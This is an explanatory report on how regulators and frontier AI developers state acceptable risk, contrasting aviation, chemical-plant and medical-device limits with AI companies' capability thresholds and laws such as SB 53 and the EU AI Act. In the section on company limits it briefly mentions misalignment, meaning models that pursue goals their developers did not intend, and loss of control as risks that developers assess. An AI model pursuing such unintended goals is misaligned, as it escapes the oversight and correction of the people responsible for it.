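# How organizations state an acceptable level of AI risk

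## What a statement of acceptable risk must contain

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that an organization or public authority will tolerate for a technology's benefits. Airliners, reactors and medicines sometimes kill people, and nobody can make them perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much danger is too much. Regulators in several industries have expressed that decision in numbers. British aviation officials did so in the 1960s for the supersonic airliner Concorde. In 1986, the report of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public, which it did in HSE (1988). Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published their own limits, mostly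 on what a model can do and seldom on how likely it is to hurt anyone.

### The basic terms

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The international standards use this definition, and Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, reproduces it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a chemical plant leak that kills fifty residents is a much bigger risk than the same chance of a leak that kills one. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. If the plant's owner fits gas detectors and the chance of the leak drops to one in ten thousand a year, the residual figure is one in ten thousand.

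Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular exposed person dies or suffers harm, such as the chance that the person living nearest an industrial plant dies in a leak this year. Societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that harms many people, such as a leak that kills fifty residents.

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that an organization or regulator says it will accept. Many authors call it a risk threshold or a risk acceptance criterion. An example is "No resident may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year from this plant." A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a direct statement of risk. An example is "Once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, we restrict who may use it." *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends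 that companies define risk tolerances and use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, it recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance that harm follows.

### One in a billion, piece by piece

HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, puts the first questions to ask about an accident plainly: "who might get hurt, how badly and how many". A usable statement of acceptable risk must go further and specify the harm, who bears it, the unit of exposure, the acceptable level of risk, the confidence that the evidence must reach, who decides, and what happens if that level is exceeded.

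Aviation has an answer to all seven. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners. Under its binding rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition in an airplane's systems "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by one or more failures or errors. The rule defines "extremely improbable" only in words, but the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines it as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

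A statement of acceptable risk must first specify the harm, because an acceptable level is meaningless without it. In airplane safety, "catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
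| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

A statement of acceptable risk must say which harms the developer counts as its own and what it compares them with. An airplane maker can assume that a crash following a systems failure counts, but an AI developer often has to consider harms that existed before its product, such as criminals breaking into computers. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harms that flow directly from the development or use of the model, including those that malicious users cause, and excluding indirect effects such as lost jobs. Where the danger already existed, they prefer a limit on marginal risk, which is the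 risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. They want this increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A statement of acceptable risk must specify its baseline, because developers use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. If a company compares each release only with the previous one, total risk can rise for years without any release exceeding the limit on added risk.

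A statement of acceptable risk must specify whose risk it covers. The aviation rule covers people on board, ground crew and others near the airplane. Other regulators define the group by location. In the American nuclear industry, the individual limit applies to people within one mile of a plant, and the societal limit to people within fifty miles. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may not need a geographic boundary, because companies sell worldwide and a cyberattack can cause harm anywhere.

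The unit of exposure is the flight hour. Aviation statisticians also count accidents per flight or per departure, but the International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time spent exposed to the danger relates best to people's lives. In principle, the FAA figure is the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the working life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, engineers usually take the probability for one flight of average length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. This can understate a danger that belongs to a single phase of flight, so the FAA tells manufacturers to divide by one hour in such cases. For example, suppose a fault matters only at landing and has a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash on each flight. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would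 pass, but dividing by one hour gives five in a billion, which fails.

Aviation can state risk per flight hour, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period would fit the business calendar, but the limit would then not cover a group that needs several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help.

The level of one in a billion per flight hour came from rough estimates. According to the FAA's history, British officials working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that the airplane's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave one in ten million for all systems. Checking that total for every hazard at once proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

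A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years logs 90 million hours. If a given catastrophic failure uses its full share of the target, one in a billion per hour, it has roughly a 9 percent chance of happening even once in that time. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure during the combined lives of all airplanes of the type. But a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would produce about nine accidents. If a modern airplane has more than a hundred, the total risk can exceed the original target even though each condition meets its own limit. The FAA defends the values by citing their record in service, and adds that they are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

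The acceptable level of risk depends on how finely the regulator divides the hazard. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single combined limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost the same as the three old limits added together. Anyone comparing two organizations' numbers should first check how many scenarios each number covers.

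The FAA also addresses confidence in the estimate. It acknowledges that data on how often components fail are too rough to support an exact figure, so a calculated three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. In return for this leeway, manufacturers must justify their assumptions and data, treat uncertainty conservatively, and build in extra margin where they cannot validate an assumption that matters. A calculation alone is generally insufficient, and a low calculated probability does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The ban on single failures also limits reliance on uncertain estimates. As a rule, a manufacturer may not argue that one part could bring down the airplane but will almost never break, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

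The figure does not cover every risk, however. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' mistakes, and it excludes sabotage from its definition of external events. Excluding sabotage leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the rule to AI, because much of the harm people fear from AI comes from deliberate misuse.

The FAA sets the acceptable level of risk, the manufacturer does the analysis, and the FAA judges whether the analysis is good enough. A frontier AI developer that writes its own limit, runs its own tests and judges the result fills all three roles. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk tolerances, and they warn that a company facing a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low risk estimates.

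A breach has consequences at two points. Before certification, a manufacturer cannot get a design approved if the airplane does not meet the standards. Once the airplane is in service, the manufacturer must notify the regulator of failures and defects it learns of and develop design changes to correct an unsafe condition, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive. These directives are legally enforceable rules under *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, and anyone who flies an airplane that does not comply breaks the law. An unsafe condition is enough to justify action in service, so nobody has to prove first that the true probability exceeded one in a billion.

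### "We will keep risk low"

Suppose an AI company publishes the sentence "we will keep risk low". A year later, a fraud ring has used its chatbot to rob several hundred pensioners, and two people have died after following its medical advice. Nobody can tell whether the company has broken its word. It may have meant only mass-casualty events. It may also have meant that risk would be low per conversation, low compared with a rival's product, or low in the opinion of its own staff. Even if the company did conclude that risk was no longer low, it has not promised to do anything about it.

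Koessler and colleagues offer a much better template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points. This specifies the harm, how it arises and the permitted increase, which must be measured from a baseline. The template still needs a period, since a limit of two percentage points in a year is different from the same limit over a decade. It also needs a standard of evidence, someone to apply it, and a consequence for exceeding the limit. The consequence could be a halt until the company has lowered the risk, a further round of tests, or a duty to notify the board or a regulator who may veto the release.

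### Per system and per person

The unit of exposure matters because changing it can make the same hazard look a thousand times smaller. In the example of the chemical plant with 1,000 neighbors, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a leak that kills one of them. Since each neighbor is equally likely to be the victim, the annual risk to any one neighbor is one in a million.

- Risk per plant: 1 in 1,000 per year.
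- Risk per person: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

Both figures are correct. The plant's owner will prefer to quote one in a million, and its opponents will prefer to quote one in a thousand. A reader who does not check the unit will think the owner and the opponents disagree about the facts.

The risk per person also doesn't show how many people could die at once. At another plant, a leak might be a thousand times rarer, at one in a million per year, but kill all 1,000 residents. Each resident would still face a one-in-a-million yearly risk, and the average number of deaths per year would still be 0.001. Many regulators set a societal limit as well, because a limit on individual risk cannot distinguish a plant that might kill one neighbor from a plant that might kill the whole town. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires attention to both individual risk and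 societal concerns, and says that the societal concerns often weigh far more in the decision. Regulators agree much less about societal limits than individual ones. Many use one in a million per year for an individual's death, but for an event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year.

With AI, the numbers being multiplied are larger. If a service has a billion users who each hold 1,000 conversations a year, a limit of one death per billion conversations allows about 1,000 deaths a year, even though the equivalent limit of one in a million per user per year sounds strict. A limit per user also doesn't cover people who never used the service, such as the victims of a weapon that someone built with its help.

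These requirements don't determine where the level should lie. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their levels from other industries or countries, and that few have worked them out from costs and benefits. Three established methods go beyond copying. Regulators of medical devices use benefit-risk analysis to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. Under the British regime known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the test is whether the people who create a risk could reasonably do more to reduce it. Insurance underwriters assess whether someone can pay for the loss.

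## What AI developers and AI laws state now

AI companies mostly publish limits on what their models can do. Some also define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and one has set limits on test scores. None of the five companies compared below sets a maximum probability of harm in the texts described here, nor do the laws that govern them.

### The companies' limits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce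 risks from AI, compared the July to September 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's documents. Companies revise these documents often, so there may be later editions of those three.

| Company | Limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Capability |
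| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model gives people "uplift", or extra ability, toward severe harm | Capability |
| Meta (July 2025) | A model can "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario | Capability |
| xAI (August 2025) | A model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest in half or more of the cases on an honesty test | Test score |

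OpenAI's text has the form of a risk tolerance but gives no numerical limit. If residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels, the model is not deployed" until further safeguards bring them down. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability, so an outsider cannot check an estimate against a limit. Staff instead consider which of three tiers of capability a model has reached, how good the safeguards are, and how much safety margin to add. They also record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. An auditor could use this record, but would have to judge the reasoning without a defined level of acceptable risk to compare it with.

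Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing a model. This standard limits the increase in the probability of harm, but "significantly" could mean a tenth of a percentage point or a doubling.

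Whether Anthropic follows these recommendations may depend on what its rivals do. It commits to delaying its work as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to delay, and the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The original 2023 policy was much stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place in time.

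Anthropic also publishes regular assessments of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) uses words to grade risk in its main claims about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It calls severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior unnoticed "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". These are estimates of the present risk and do not state what likelihood would be unacceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses similar language in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

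A company can still act on a judgment of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But outsiders can't use a word like "small" to predict such a decision, or to tell when the company should have made one but didn't.

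Google DeepMind and Meta attach clearer consequences to their thresholds. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", the company must apply a mitigation plan or suspend deployment until it has addressed the risks. Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift toward a catastrophe, withholds one that gives significant uplift, and stops developing one that uniquely enables a complete catastrophic scenario. Both companies therefore specify what happens at the limit, which is one of the elements missing from "we will keep risk low". The weakness is in how companies chose their limits. The Future of Life Institute found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published how it defined its thresholds, and that Anthropic had admitted in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

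xAI is the exception with numbers. Its 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The model must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Nobody has to argue about what "significant" means to apply these limits. They also measure how a model behaves, so they take some account of safeguards such as training it to refuse.

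But xAI's figures are limits on test scores, not on the probability of harm. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI has not tied them to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. If a model answers dangerous questions at random 1 time in 20, someone who tries fourteen times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The danger depends on how many people try, how much an answer helps them, and how many of them could turn it into a weapon, none of which a test score measures. The honesty limit is even harder to interpret, because MASK deliberately puts models under pressure to lie, so a rate of almost one in two there does not show how often a model would lie in ordinary use.

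### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording also makes enforcement harder, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company exceeded a risk level it never specified.

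SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. OpenAI uses almost the same definition but counts only deaths. Anthropic instead uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic", with examples such as threats to human existence, and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

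The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set a level of severity but not of probability. For example, they don't distinguish between a developer that estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that its model contributes to an incident that kills 60 people and one that estimates a chance of 1 in a million.

- First developer: 60 × 1/100 = 0.6 expected deaths per year.
- Second developer: 60 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00006 expected deaths per year.

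The first risk is ten thousand times larger, but both concern a catastrophe under SB 53's definition, and the definition doesn't determine whether either developer may release its model. Only the word "material" concerns probability, and the definition gives no figure for it. The FAA also defines "catastrophic" by a number of deaths, but it then adds a one-in-a-billion limit on probability, which SB 53 lacks.

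Because the definition also requires the harm to occur "in a single incident," an organization that uses it as its only measure of severity will leave out harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 1,000 people one at a time, the total would be twenty times the legal figure, but no single incident would reach it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets no maximum probability. GovAI observes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those frameworks state no probability, which may help explain why the laws set no maximum.

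Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define that level. Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights.

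Developers can show that they comply with those rules by signing a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each risk they identify. They must also explain why the approach ensures safety and apply safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail.

Of these rules, the Code comes closest to requiring a complete statement of acceptable risk. However, its measurable thresholds need not be probabilities. Companies can define their tiers by what a model can do, and estimates of risk are optional. OpenAI wrote its three tiers for this purpose, and all three describe capabilities.

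In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that lets users set their own risk tolerance. According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST asks organizations why they are developing a system, what the system requires, who has a stake in it, and in which settings people will use it. The answers help specify the harm and who is exposed to it. But two organizations could answer every question with equal care and still accept levels of risk that differ by a factor of a thousand.

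### How outside graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. The graders wanted each company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions, even qualitative ones.

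Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. The graders also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes tolerances. So a company could improve its governance a great deal by copying its rivals, but it would have to look outside the industry for a risk tolerance.

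One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the model framework behind the scoring criteria, so companies lose marks for departing from an ideal they may not share. The study also measures whether a commitment appears in a document, which can differ from what the company does. And the grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. But the finding on tolerances doesn't depend much on the weighting or the graders' judgment, because anyone can check that these documents don't state a maximum probability.

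The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not grade companies, but it reaches a similar result. It describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as qualitative and finds numerical limits on acceptable risk only at xAI. It finds no published safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades companies on 33 indicators in six domains. Most of the indicators concern matters other than risk tolerance, so a company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether it has defined one.

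### For and against capability thresholds

The best argument for capability thresholds is that companies can test for them before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Testers can give a model that task and see how far it gets. A model that meets this threshold requires stronger safeguards.

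A limit on probability would have required OpenAI to estimate how many criminals would get past its safeguards, which targets they would choose and how fast defenders would repair the flaws. There is little history on which to base such estimates, and Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so AI developers can't learn from accidents the way older industries did. OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability, and considers this an obstacle to making safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

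Capability is still harder to measure than this argument suggests. OpenAI's routine tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, so a high score does not establish that the model has the ability, though a low score can help rule it out. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of testing as the minimum the model can do, because users with better tools may get more out of it. OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sound way to handle doubt, and a company with a numerical tolerance would need a similar rule.

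Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

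Applying this threshold has taken a lot of judgment, even though it looks precise. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version of the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since reworded the threshold more than once, and it concedes in its policy that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two judgments are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But capability thresholds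 were attractive because a company could measure today whether it had met them, and Anthropic based this decision on a forecast.

Even a perfect capability test would leave out much of what determines the risk. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, which therefore fall on the same side of any capability threshold, and each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with one. The first company has 1,000 users, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about one in a million. The second has 100 million users, so the chance is almost 1 in 10.

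Stelling and colleagues also argue, rightly it seems, that a company has a risk tolerance even if it doesn't state one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains. Outsiders can't examine an unwritten tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it. A company can use both a stated tolerance and capability thresholds, since it can work out the thresholds from the tolerance.

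### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several of these limits depend on comparing a model with a baseline. Meta considers what a model "uniquely" enables, and OpenAI considers how much help a model gives beyond the tools of 2021. The comparison makes sense because a company should not take the blame for dangers that would exist without its product, but it becomes a problem when the baseline changes.

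Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of catastrophic attack was 1 percent in 2023, and a company allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk left by its previous model.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
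| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

Every release passes, and the company can truthfully call each increase small, but after five releases the risk has doubled. If the company had instead limited the total increase since 2023 to 0.5 points, it would have had to stop before the third release.

Measuring risk relative to competitors can hide even more of it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 2 percent. Having both models available leaves the chance at 2 percent, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can then correctly report that its model's marginal risk is zero, since withdrawing it would change nothing, even though the two models together cause the whole increase. Stelling and colleagues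 found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Anthropic has a serious argument for considering what competitors do. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI development moves, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and each will tend to see itself as the careful one.

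Anthropic has put some checks on its own use of the marginal risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the risk it adds is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. These checks make the argument harder to use casually, but they set no limit on total risk.

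A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The comparison will get harder over time, because testers will struggle to find people who gained none of their skills from newer AI. A fixed baseline also doesn't settle which company must stop when several have together used up the allowance.

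No single developer can settle what level of AI risk is acceptable. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for shared safety standards. The limit it proposes is on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

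## Weighing benefit against harm in medical devices

Doctors implant artificial heart valves knowing that a few patients will die from the operation, because most will live longer with the valve than without it. Regulators of medical devices make the same kind of trade. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskiest devices before they go on sale by "weighing any probable benefit to health" against any probable risk of injury or illness. FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) sets out this legal test. The acceptable level of risk therefore differs by device, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of death might be acceptable for a heart valve but would not be for a contact lens.

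### The manufacturer's procedure

Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria, including criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and writes them into a plan at the start of a project. Setting the criteria early matters because engineers who already know how dangerous their product is will be tempted to set the limit just above that level of risk.

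The company then lists the device's intended uses, its foreseeable misuses and the hazards of each, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. In an invented example, the plan for a pump that drips drugs into a vein allows at most one death per 10 million uses from any single hazard. The pump delivers an overdose once in 10,000 uses, and one overdose in 100 is fatal. The engineers add a sensor that stops 95 percent of overdoses.

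- Without the sensor: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 death per 1 million uses, which fails.
- With the sensor: 1/1,000,000 × 0.05 = 1 death per 20 million uses, which passes.

ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as the sensor, and then warnings and training, which work only if a nurse remembers them. The company must also check whether a safeguard creates new dangers. For example, the sensor might stop the pump by mistake and leave a patient without a drug.

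If the residual risk exceeds the limit and the company can't practicably reduce it further, the company may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the company has to change the device, narrow its use or give it up. The company also judges all the residual risks together and keeps collecting data after the device goes on sale.

This procedure is hard to apply to software, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a valve does. Engineers often assume that the software will fail, then ask how bad the result would be and what else would prevent the harm. AI developers who can't estimate the chance of a failure could adopt the same cautious rule.

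European law is stricter about when a manufacturer may stop reducing risk. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under a cost-based test such as the British ALARP regime, the pump's maker could leave out a second sensor if it cost grossly more than the added safety was worth, but the European definition doesn't mention cost. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 included annexes stating that the ALARP approach conflicted with European law because it let manufacturers consider economics.

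The European rule prevents a company from using cost as a reason not to reduce a risk, but it sets no obvious point at which the company can stop, since engineers can almost always add another sensor. Higher costs can also reduce the device's benefit. If the extra sensors make the pump so expensive that hospitals buy half as many, some patients will go without treatment.

### The FDA's factors and its treatment of uncertainty

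In *Medical Devices with Indications Associated with Weight Loss* (2026), the FDA applies the same factors as in its 2012 general guidance on benefit and risk. Reviewers consider the type, size, likelihood and duration of a device's benefits, and the severity, number, frequency and duration of any harmful events. They also consider the disease, alternative treatments, ways to reduce the risk and what patients want. The FDA has no formula for combining these factors, so reviewers who agree on every factor could still disagree about the device.

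Uncertainty is a separate factor. It can come from a weak study design, a wide range of statistical error or a sham effect, in which patients improve because they believe they are receiving treatment. Sham effects are a real danger with weight-loss devices. The Garren-Edwards gastric bubble went on sale in the 1980s, and later studies found that adding it to a weight-loss program worked no better than adding a sham procedure, as MassDevice reported.

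The FDA can accept more uncertainty about a device when patients have few alternatives, and it can require the manufacturer to run a further study after approval. According to *FDA says 'maybe' to advisory in guidance for PMA benefit-risk* (McCarty, 2019), the agency "generally expects" to hold an advisory hearing if it has questions about the data from such a study. The agency can also limit approval to the patients who benefit most. In one of its hypothetical examples, a knee implant has disappointing results in the trial as a whole but helps the patients in the worst pain, and a survey indicates that those patients would find the trade-off acceptable. The FDA might then approve the implant only for those patients.

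### Matching weight loss to risk

Obesity devices gave the FDA a reason to be more explicit. They range from balloons that a doctor removes after six months to permanent implants, and the agency approved only three between 1985 and 2012. In *Benefit-risk paradigm for clinical trial design of obesity devices*, FDA officials Lerner, Whang and Nipper (2012) proposed a scheme for telling companies in advance how much benefit a device of a given risk had to deliver. They described it as a tool for planning trials, and the agency presented it to an advisory panel in May 2012.

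The FDA's proposed scheme sorted obesity devices into three levels by the share of patients who suffered various harms within a year. BioCentury's *FDA proposes new benefit-risk assessment for obesity devices* gave the limits for the lowest level, and MassDevice gave examples for the middle one.

| Level | Highest share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild events: up to 100%. Intermediate events: 2 to 5%. More severe events: under 0.1% |
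| 2 | Tissue damage that needs no operation: under 20%. Hospitalization without surgery: under 5%. Hospitalization with surgery: under 1% |
| 3 | Anything above the limits for Level 2 |

A Level 3 device would have to produce more weight loss than a Level 1 device. The panel agreed with the principle. One member, the Harvard surgeon Steven Schwaitzberg, said of permanent implants that "you should have higher expectations of the weight loss". The company measured the harm first, and the harm determined how well the device had to work. This reversed the order of the aviation rule, in which the severity of a failure determines how rare it must be.

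But the scheme couldn't determine how much weight loss would justify a given risk of complications. Doctors and officials could guess, but the people who would live with both the weight and the implant had a better claim to decide, and the FDA chose to ask them. Panel members worried about adjusting the acceptable risk to match what patients said they would tolerate, and pointed out that surgeons also have to be willing to take the risk.

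### The patient survey

The FDA worked with RTI Health Solutions, a research group, on what the agency calls the first national survey of this kind about weight-loss devices. The results, published in 2015, cover 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity. They came from an online panel designed to represent the population, and the researchers sampled by BMI to get precise estimates for both heavier and lighter patients.

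The survey was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical products whose features vary. The devices differed in how much weight patients lost, how long the loss lasted and how much related illnesses improved. They also differed in the chance of death, side effects, time in the hospital, type of surgery and dietary restrictions. When a respondent picks a device with greater weight loss and a higher chance of death, the choice gives some evidence of how much added risk they would accept for the extra weight loss. After hundreds of people have made many such choices, researchers can use a statistical model to assign points to each feature.

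In the usual model, the share of respondents who choose each option depends only on the difference in points between the two. If the options are worth the same, half of the respondents should choose each. If one is worth one point more, about 73 percent should choose it, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The researchers estimate the points from the observed percentages.

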